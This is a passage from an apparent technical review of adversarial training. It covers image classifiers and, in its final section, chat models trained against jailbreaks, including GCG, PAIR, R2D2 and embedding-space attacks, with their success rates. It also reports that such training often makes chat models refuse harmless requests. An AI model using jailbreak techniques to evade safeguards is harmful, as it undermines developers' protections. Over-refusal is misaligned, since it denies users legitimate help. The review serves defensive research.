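In this example, an attacked input from class +1 typically has a strong feature that indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. Inputs like that also occur naturally, and nearly all of them belong to class −1. The best possible clean classifier should therefore label the attacked input −1, but the correct label under the theorem is still +1. Attacks on photographs are supposed to be different, because the budget is meant to be too small to change what the picture shows.

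Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other. They calculated the ℓ∞ distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. One of their datasets was Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Data | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
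|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the gap of 0.212 is about 54 levels out of 255, while attacks that move two images by 8 levels each can close a gap of at most 16 levels.

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input is perfectly accurate and resists every perturbation up to r. An attacker who moves an image of a cat by at most r leaves it within r of the cat class and at least r from every other class, so "cat" stays the nearest class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these datasets.

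This result counters one point made by Tsipras and colleagues, whose proof depends on classes that the attacker can make overlap. But large distances between classes don't make them easy to tell apart, since even two photographs of the same ship would probably differ by more than 54 levels in at least one colour value. The proof behind this result also assumes that the classifier knows every possible cat picture, whereas a real classifier has seen a few thousand.

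Pixel distance also doesn't determine whether a perturbation can change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer clearly show their original class, even though no real image of another class is close to them. The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe may be real for those images, which make up a small share of the test set.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) accepts that ordinary classifiers learn well from data and that a robust classifier exists, since human vision is one, but questions whether it follows that a robust classifier can be learned. It studies a family of data distributions in which both premises hold. A similar example uses inputs with 31 coordinates. The first 30 are each +1 or −1, and the label is some arbitrary function of them. The last is tiny and always has the same sign as the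 label. An ordinary classifier reads the last coordinate and is always right. An attacker can reverse that coordinate because it is so small, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which means seeing most of its roughly one billion input combinations. A million examples would therefore not be enough to learn a perfect robust classifier, even though one exists.

### How limited data produces a trade-off

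Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that training on perturbed inputs can lower clean accuracy even when every added label is correct and the model can represent the true function exactly. Their simplest case is a linear model with three weights and fewer training examples than weights. Training selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data.

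Adding a correct training example can make a model worse. Suppose the true weights of a linear model are (2, 0, 1), and training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. From a single example, the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1, the model learns (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 2, changes the learned weights to (1, 1, 1). The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is off by 1. If the first coordinate has variance 1 in real inputs and the second has variance 10, the average squared error rises from 4 to 11. This happens because the new example determines only the sum of the first two weights, and training splits that sum equally between them. A third example, (1, 0, 0) with output 2, would determine all three weights and remove the error.

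On this account the trade-off should shrink as training data grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had seemingly found the opposite. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and the robust networks fell behind only with more images. Both findings can be true, because when data is very scarce, perturbed images act as extra training examples and keep the network from relying on chance patterns in the sample. Neither experiment shows what would happen with unlimited data.

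The extra data for adversarial training can be unlabelled. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels a large set of unlabelled images, and adversarial training then uses those images along with the original ones. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for linear regression without noise, this removes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it improved both over adversarial training alone at every training set size they tried, and the gains were largest for the smallest sets. Their earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), uses a toy problem to explain why: an ordinary classifier needs only a few labels to become accurate, so it can supply the labels that the robust classifier lacks.

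Tsipras and colleagues showed that a trade-off can be built into the data, so no training method is guaranteed to avoid one. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that a shortage of data alone can also cause a trade-off. For the standard image tests, the second explanation has much more support, because adding data has recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Why robustness needs more examples

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. According to Tsipras and colleagues' summary of the result, robust accuracy requires more examples by a factor that grows as a power of the number of input coordinates. With unlimited data, a classifier in this setting can be both robust and accurate, so the difficulty lies entirely in learning one from limited data.

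In the Gaussian model, each class is a cloud of points spread evenly around a centre. A made-up example shows where the gap comes from. The inputs have 10,000 coordinates. The centre of class +1 has +1 or −1 in each coordinate, the centre of class −1 is its negative, and every coordinate carries random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each coordinate by 0.5.

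| Training examples | Typical clean margin | Attacker's shift | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,800 | over 99.9% | about 56% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | over 99.9% | about 99.5% |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | 5,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

One training example is enough for clean accuracy. The weights learned from it are full of errors, but on an ordinary input those errors push the score in random directions and mostly cancel. An attacker can shift the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. Nothing cancels in that sum, so every error in the weights helps the attacker. Training on more examples makes the errors smaller.

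The gap widens in higher dimensions. With 100 million coordinates and noise of 50, one example still gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but 95% robust accuracy takes about 500. In this model, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. The gap arises because small errors that average out on clean inputs add up under attack. This should also happen with photographs, but the exact rate means little for them because they don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

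### Robust overfitting and generated images

The shortage of data shows up during training as robust overfitting, a decline in robust test accuracy after the learning rate first drops. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter studied it in a 2020 paper, *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also happens with multi-step attacks. The simplest remedy is to test the network on held-out images during training and keep the version that resisted attack best. With this, ordinary PGD training does about as well as the more elaborate TRADES. On RobustBench, Rice and colleagues' network has 53.42% robust accuracy and the TRADES network, which is smaller, has 53.08%.

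Yang and colleagues found large differences between training and test accuracy for PGD training, TRADES and robust self-training. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the difference for the last two. Newer methods have nearly removed the decline in accuracy under attack between the best version of a network and the final one. With ReBAT, these versions scored 50.72% and 50.70% under AutoAttack. But accuracy under attack is still around 50%, so preventing the decline doesn't make up for missing data.

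Extra images help much more. The next table gives four RobustBench results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all for the same network design, a wide network with 70 layers.

| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| From outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

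Training recipes also improved over these years, so the extra data doesn't explain all of the gains. The first two rows come from the same paper, though, and there the extra images added about 6 points of clean accuracy and 9 points of robust accuracy. Bunzel puts the ordinary accuracy of a similar design at 95.34%. Compared with that figure, the loss in clean accuracy fell from about 10 points to about 2.

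Wu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, training the same vision transformer for the same number of epochs and varying only the share of generated images in the training data. They measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
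| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The network trained without real photographs scored about 17 points higher on both measures than the one trained only on real photographs. Transformers are known to need a lot of data, so a convolutional network would probably gain less. Wu and colleagues had so many images that they could also skip the usual held-out test and keep the final version of the network.

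Generated images help even though RobustBench counts these networks as using no extra data. This is probably because the generator has learned how photographs of cats vary and can produce millions of new ones, whereas a network trained by attacking the same 50,000 images thousands of times ends up memorising how to defend those images. The benefit depends on having a generator that imitates the data well, which is easier to get for small photographs of ten familiar things than for medical scans. A team without a good generator or a large pool of unlabelled images can expect losses closer to those of the early models.

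Better training methods can raise both clean and robust accuracy without new data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports improving both over PGD training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of small ImageNet images. Two systems on RobustBench instead mix the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, which requires running two networks on every input. Both reach about 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 69.71% and 68.06% robust accuracy.

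### Some classes lose more than others

An average can hide a large drop in accuracy for one class. If clean accuracy falls by an average of 8 points across ten equally common classes, nine may have lost 4 points each and the tenth 44. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, reports that Xu and colleagues found adversarial training can produce severe differences between classes in both clean accuracy and robustness. Other researchers cited in the survey found the same differences, and that giving the weaker classes more weight in the loss function lowered overall performance.

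The weak-feature argument may explain why this happens. Cats and dogs share most of their obvious features, so a classifier has to separate them by finer details, which a small perturbation can more easily reverse. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can hardly change the features that distinguish a ship from either animal. If adversarial training discards the fine details, accuracy should fall most on cats and dogs. Accuracy by class is therefore worth measuring before deploying a robust model, especially when the hard class is the one that matters, such as pedestrians for a self-driving car.

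### What a robust network gains besides robustness

The features a network learns through adversarial training can be more useful for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that robust ImageNet networks were less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones but often did better when retrained for other image tasks. A designer starting a new task may therefore prefer to retrain a robust network even if nobody is going to attack it.

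Tsipras and colleagues had already noticed that robust networks respond to features that people recognise. Their plots of the loss gradient at each pixel followed the edges of objects for robust networks and looked like noise for ordinary ones. They also attacked both kinds of network with budgets far larger than those used in training. The altered images often looked to people like members of the new class if the network was robust, and like noisy copies of the original if it was not.

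Robust networks do not necessarily classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because each choice matched exactly one network of the pair. The results from 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

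## Which attacks does adversarial training fail to cover?

Adversarial training protects a model against the kind of change used in training, but often protects it much less against other kinds. Most of the robust accuracies given so far come from networks trained and tested on the same kind and size of perturbation. In practice, an attacker could rotate the picture, put a sticker on the object or make a bigger change.

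### What the training objective leaves out

The inner maximisation searches one set of perturbations, such as those that change each colour value by at most 8 levels. The objective does not penalise a high loss outside that set. Some protection usually extends slightly beyond it, because a network's scores tend to change gradually, but training gives no reason to expect much protection further out.

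In the earlier worked example, one step of adversarial training gave the two-input classifier weights of (2.165, −0.560), and no change of up to 0.3 per coordinate could make it fail. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.4, the worst-case margin drops from +0.20 to −0.07 and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The attacker can also succeed by lowering only the first coordinate, by 0.5. This is a smaller total change than moving both coordinates by 0.3, but it brings the margin down to −0.06 because it falls entirely on the coordinate with the larger weight.

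Sets of allowed changes with different shapes can overlap, so training on one may partly protect against another. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 who spreads the change evenly moves each colour value by about 2 levels, well within an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. The same attacker could instead move a single colour value by 127 levels, which ℓ∞ training with that budget does not cover.

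### Larger budgets and unfamiliar changes

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against attacks not used in their training. One attack warps the image, and another alters the frequency components that JPEG compression uses. Others add fog, snow or striped noise, adjusted to cause errors. The last is an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total size of the changes across all pixels.

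Each attack runs at six sizes. A network's score is its total accuracy across the six sizes, as a percentage of the total for the best networks trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its designer had known the attack in advance. In the table, ℓ∞ budgets are in levels out of 255, and the last column averages the six unfamiliar attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unfamiliar attacks |
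|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1 level | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

The network trained at 1 level scored 46.4 in the ℓ∞ column, which covers attacks of 1 to 32 levels, so most of the budgets it was tested on were larger than the one it was trained with. Raising the training budget to about 4 levels improved the scores against all the attacks. Beyond 8 levels, the ℓ∞ score kept rising while the other scores fell, so a designer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would think the network was improving.

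Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". That seems too harsh, since training at 4 levels tripled the score on the unfamiliar attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. The absolute level of protection is harder to judge, because every attack had to produce a specific, randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

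Training methods that don't use adversarial examples also helped somewhat. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the unfamiliar-attack score of a 50-layer network from 13.2 to 23.2. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score only from 13.4 to 19.0. Extra data has improved ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 far more, but in that case the extra images were used for adversarial training.

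Rotations are a harder case for ℓ∞-trained networks. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network at 4/255 that classified 71.0% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attack. When the attacker could also rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels, the network classified only 8.7% of images correctly under both kinds of attack. An ordinary network classifies 5.9% correctly under rotations and shifts alone, so ℓ∞ training gave almost no protection against them. A network trained on rotations and shifts, in turn, scored 0.0% under ℓ∞ attack.

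### Patches and other large changes

A 5 by 5 pixel adversarial patch covers about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change a colour value by up to 255 levels, roughly 30 times the usual ℓ∞ budget.

Designers can train on patches instead. *IPG* (2025) trained an object detector, a network that locates and names the objects in a picture, on equal parts clean and patched images. The detector became much more robust to the patches used in training and to patches of random noise. But an attacker can make new patches. Gu and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Segment and Recover*, point out that such training works only if the designer can efficiently generate patches like the attacker's. Their defence is a purifier that finds the patch and repaints the area under it. It needs no training on patches, but it looks for unusual fine texture, so it also relies on an assumption about the attack.

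Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested obvious changes to images on Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network. In one attack, the attacker could repaint the background but not the digit or its immediate surroundings. Anyone could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy was 0%. In another, they drew a single line across each image at a random position and angle. This attack used no knowledge of the network, and half the time it caused an error within six tries. They also mention that inverting an image's colours fools classifiers that weren't trained on inverted images.

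### Training against several kinds of attack

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of perturbation, which Tramèr and Boneh tried in two ways. Their "max" strategy generates an adversarial example of each kind for every image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This suits defence against an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each image. The "avg" strategy trains on all the examples and averages their losses, with the aim of good average performance across the attacks.

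Either way, the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Training against three kinds of seven-step attack takes about 22 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, compared with 8 for one kind.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some kinds of robustness are mutually exclusive. Their example, taken from Tsipras and colleagues, has one strong feature and, in the numbers used earlier, 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.03y. One attacker may change every feature by 0.06 (ℓ∞), and another may make changes that sum to 2 (ℓ1).

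| The classifier uses | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Only the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The ℓ1 attacker can use its whole perturbation budget to reverse the strong feature. The same budget has little effect on the weak features, because it shifts their sum by only 2 and the sum is typically 300.

A better classifier cannot resolve this conflict. The ℓ∞ attacker can take an input of class +1 and make its weak features indicate −1 while its strong feature still indicates +1. The ℓ1 attacker can produce an input that looks the same by reversing the strong feature of an input of class −1. Any answer is wrong for one of the two, so the average accuracy under the two attacks cannot exceed 50%, which is the accuracy of always answering +1. A second theorem gives nearly the same limit for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations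 and shifts, which can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones.

Results on real images were much less extreme. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that were still classified correctly under both attacks in each pair. The ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, and the ℓ1 attacker's changes may total up to 2,000 pixel-intensity levels.

| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotations |
|---|---|---|
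| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row is the accuracy of the weaker of two specialised networks, each tested only on the attack it was trained on. Training on both attacks comes within about 5 points of that accuracy, a modest loss for covering a second kind of attack. The difference between "max" and "avg" is too small to be informative with 1,000 test images. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* suggests that restarting the attacks might lower these accuracies, though Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

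Results on MNIST were much worse. A network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together classified only about half of the images correctly under attack, partly because of gradient masking. Like the network that Mądry and colleagues inspected, it learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel above that threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, by concentrating the change in a few pixels, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Even training with multi-step attacks can therefore produce a network that has a low training loss on ℓ1 and ℓ2 examples but is still vulnerable to attacks that use only its answers.

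An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the pixel budget. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on networks trained with "max".

| Data and attacks | One kind per image | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

An attacker gains little by mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. In a linear model, if the full ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by 0.8 and the full ℓ1 attack lowers it by 0.6, using each at half strength lowers it by 0.7, less than the full ℓ∞ attack alone. By contrast, a rotation moves pixel values to positions with different weights, so a rotation and a pixel perturbation can reinforce each other.

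Adding a second attack to training doesn't reliably help against a third. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together raised the best score on unfamiliar attacks from 50.7 to 50.9, but took twice the computation of ℓ2 training alone. Training against one attack can even weaken a network against others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that training against strong warping made networks more resistant to it but less resistant to every other attack tested. Outside images, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training text-ranking models on word-level attacks did not reliably protect them against inserted passages.

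### Adding each new attack as it appears

Repeatedly finding new attacks and training on them can still leave a program open to others. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Each attacker was another program that learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes using legal moves. After nine rounds of attack and defence, the defended program beat the earlier attackers in nearly every game. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. This attacker won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% when the defender searched 65,536.

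Most of the successful attacks were variations on one trick, which makes KataGo misjudge a group of stones that forms a ring. Human amateurs easily learn to handle it. The defence therefore failed to generalise even within one family of attacks, and in a game whose rules make defence easier by limiting what an attacker can do. However, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attacker took little compute, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work.

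### Are small perturbations the wrong problem?

Gilmer and colleagues object to treating research on small perturbations as security work. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must evade software that recognises the broadcast, but viewers will tolerate cropping and borders. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning.

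An attacker may not need to alter an image at all if the classifier already misclassifies some clean ones, and adversarial training usually adds such errors. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an attacker submitting unaltered photographs would need about 21 tries on average to find an error in the normally trained network, but only about 8 for the PGD-trained one.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees on this point in the same paper. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should weight clean and robust accuracy by how often they expect attacks. On Mądry and colleagues' figures, the PGD-trained network makes fewer errors overall only if ℓ∞ attacks make up more than about 16% of inputs. That share would be high for most services, though a deliberately caused error can be far more harmful than an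 accidental one.

The usual justification for testing with small perturbations is Carlini and colleagues' argument that they are a minimum test. The test is also practical because nobody has to relabel images after such small changes. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues add that the best solutions have mostly been optimised for the test itself and have not carried over.

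The minimum-test argument is sound for models that fail, as even the best CIFAR-10 networks often do, but it supports few conclusions about models that pass. Kang and colleagues' results also show that pursuing a better ℓ∞ score can make a model less robust to other changes, so the score is a poor target on its own. The score is an even weaker guide outside images. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that pixel distances have some meaning for human perception, but that researchers have rarely examined whether the same assumptions suit the tables of measurements used in computer security.

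### Do trained detectors have the same weakness?

Detectors trained on example attacks also depend on which attacks were used. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) retrained systems that watch computer networks for intrusions, with three labels: normal, attack and adversarial. The paper calls this adversarial training, but the third label makes the system a detector, like the extra class described earlier. The average success rate of attacks fell from 56% to 25%, but the gains varied with the attack and the training examples.

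Adversarial training with a strong attack depends less on which attack is used. A network that resists PGD usually also resists other attack programs within the same budget. By contrast, a detector trained on a fixed collection of examples may learn only the traces that one program leaves. This is probably why the detector on inner layers did worse against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack.

Some detectors don't use attack examples at all. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) train weaknesses into a network as bait. An attacker's search tends to find these easy routes to a wrong label, and the detector recognises the pattern they produce inside the network. This works against several standard attacks, but it depends on the search finding the planted weaknesses, and attacks designed to counter them weakened the defence.

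A separate detector is easier to update than an adversarially trained classifier. When a new attack appears, the operator can collect examples and retrain the detector without changing the classifier. This can be enough against attackers who reuse a known method because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, any fixed procedure produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which a defender can learn to recognise. Updating an adversarially trained classifier changes the classifier itself, which risks reducing its clean accuracy or its robustness to older attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) mentions continual robust training, which adapts a model to new attacks without rebuilding it each time.

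## Does adversarial training work for language models?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. Adversarial training can make jailbreaks much rarer. As with image models, it protects best against attacks like those used in training. It also often makes chat models refuse harmless requests.

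### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can raise a colour value in an image by one level, but can change text only by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens. The search for a good attack on a language model therefore cannot simply follow the gradient in small steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill 20 positions.

Text also has no good counterpart to the perturbation budget used for images. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep it. A jailbreaker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of an original text anyway. As Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of attacks on language models and defences against them, the attacker can write any prompt from scratch. Adversarial training for chat models therefore has to restrict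 what the model will output, rather than make the answer stable around each input as it does for images.

The distinction between elimination and detection is also different for language models. An image classifier that refuses to label an altered picture of a cat has failed to give the right label. When someone asks a chat model for help with a crime, refusing is the right answer, so a refusal meets the success conditions for both elimination and detection. The two conditions differ only on harmless requests. A model trained against jailbreaks therefore also needs to be tested, as a detector does, for how often it refuses ordinary users.

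Measuring attack success is harder too, because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Mazeika and colleagues found that one neglected setting, the length of the answer the judge sees, could change measured success rates by up to 30%. The classifier they built to judge answers agrees with people on about 93% of them. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking depended on the measure of success. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more informative than comparisons between papers.

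### Training on examples that people write

The most direct method is to pay people to find failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, worked with a language model that wrote the next sentence of a story. A second, smaller model had to reject any sentence in which a character came to harm. They trained this second model on stories and then ran three rounds of attack and retraining:

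1. Contractors wrote passages in which someone was injured but which the classifier accepted. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also accepted. This gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This gave another 4,904.

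People labelled all the examples, since some supposed failures turned out to contain no injury. After adversarial training, the average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool, and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

The classifier did as well on ordinary stories after adversarial training as before. Both times, it missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That false positive rate is very high, but it did little damage here because the story model could generate another sentence. Readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as unfiltered ones.

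Ziegler and colleagues wanted a system that would never fail, and doubling the time it takes to find a failure falls far short of that. Members of the research team also found more blatant failures than the contractors did, so the contractors' times probably overstate how hard the classifier was to fool. The project trained a filter on another model's output, so the complete system is a detection defence. The project is an early example of using adversarial training to strengthen a detector.

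### Training on prompts found by search

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so later work automated the attacks. Mazeika and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a program that uses gradients to choose changes to a prompt's tokens that make a given harmful answer more likely. GCG takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor to produce one attack prompt for a model with 7 billion weights, which is far too long to start from scratch for every training example.

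Their method, R2D2, borrows an idea from "free" adversarial training and keeps its attacks from one update to the next:

1. Draw 8 prompts from a pool of 180, each paired with the harmful answer that the attack is trying to produce.
2. Improve each prompt with five GCG steps against the current weights.
3. Update the weights to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
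4. Return the improved prompts to the pool. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

If p is the probability of the harmful answer and q the probability of the refusal, the loss on an attack prompt is

−ln(1 − p) − ln q.

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the loss on these two terms is about 0.92. If training lowers p to 0.01 and raises q to 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.06. A model could also reach a low loss on these terms by refusing everything, so training includes ordinary conversations to prevent this.

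Attacking the current model during training seems to matter. Earlier researchers trained on a fixed collection of harmful prompts, with results that Mazeika and colleagues describe as negative. Training with R2D2 took 16 hours on eight graphics processors. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which was among the most robust models of its time.

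R2D2 improved robustness to every attack in the benchmark, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model wrote the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may have to include several different kinds of attack. Research on image classifiers found the same problem, since training on ℓ∞ perturbations protected less well against rotated pictures.

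### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else. An embedding can change by a small amount in any direction, so PGD works on it almost as it does on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to avoid searching for prompts. Given a harmful request with tokens v₁ … vₙ, the attack replaces each embedding E(vᵢ) with

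E(vᵢ) + δᵢ, where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

and takes ten gradient steps that make a harmful answer more likely. For Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, ε was 7.5% of the average size of an embedding. The weights then change so that the model refuses in spite of the perturbation.

The perturbed embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type such an attack. Researchers train on them hoping that a model that refuses under these artificial attacks will also refuse under real ones.

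Xhonneux and colleagues tried two versions. CAT uses much the same losses as R2D2, with seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request. CAPO needs no ordinary conversations, because it compares the model with its original version. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.25, the setting for one of the models, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of refusing have risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Raising the odds further increases the loss, which discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour.

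The table shows results on 40 harmful requests, so each request is worth 2.5 percentage points. In PAIR, another language model writes the attack prompts. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10. The last two models are Phi-3-mini, from Microsoft, and Mistral 7B.

| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
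| Zephyr | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| Zephyr with CAT | 5% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |

The paper's text gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40% instead of 60%, but either figure is much worse than CAT's 10%. Robustness to embedding attacks clearly carries over to real prompts, though not reliably. CAT gave no protection against PAIR on Phi-3-mini and very little on Mistral. The same CAPO training without perturbations barely changed attack success rates, so the perturbations were responsible for the gain.

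The table also shows a larger loss in conversation quality than Mazeika and colleagues suggested. They compared R2D2's score of 6.0 with 6.5 for a version of Mistral. Zephyr, which they call the natural comparison for R2D2, scores 7.28 in the table, about a point and a half higher than R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues count 166 million forward and backward passes for R2D2 and 0.55 million for CAPO, about 300 times fewer. Their count assumes 2,000 updates of R2D2 with 32 attacks each, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with 8 attacks each. With those settings, CAPO would still need closer to 20 times fewer passes. A version of CAPO with a one-step attack reduced GCG's success rate on a small model by 62.5 percentage points and showed no sign of the collapse that affects one-step training on images. But that test used only GCG, which relies on gradients, so it can't rule out gradient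 masking.

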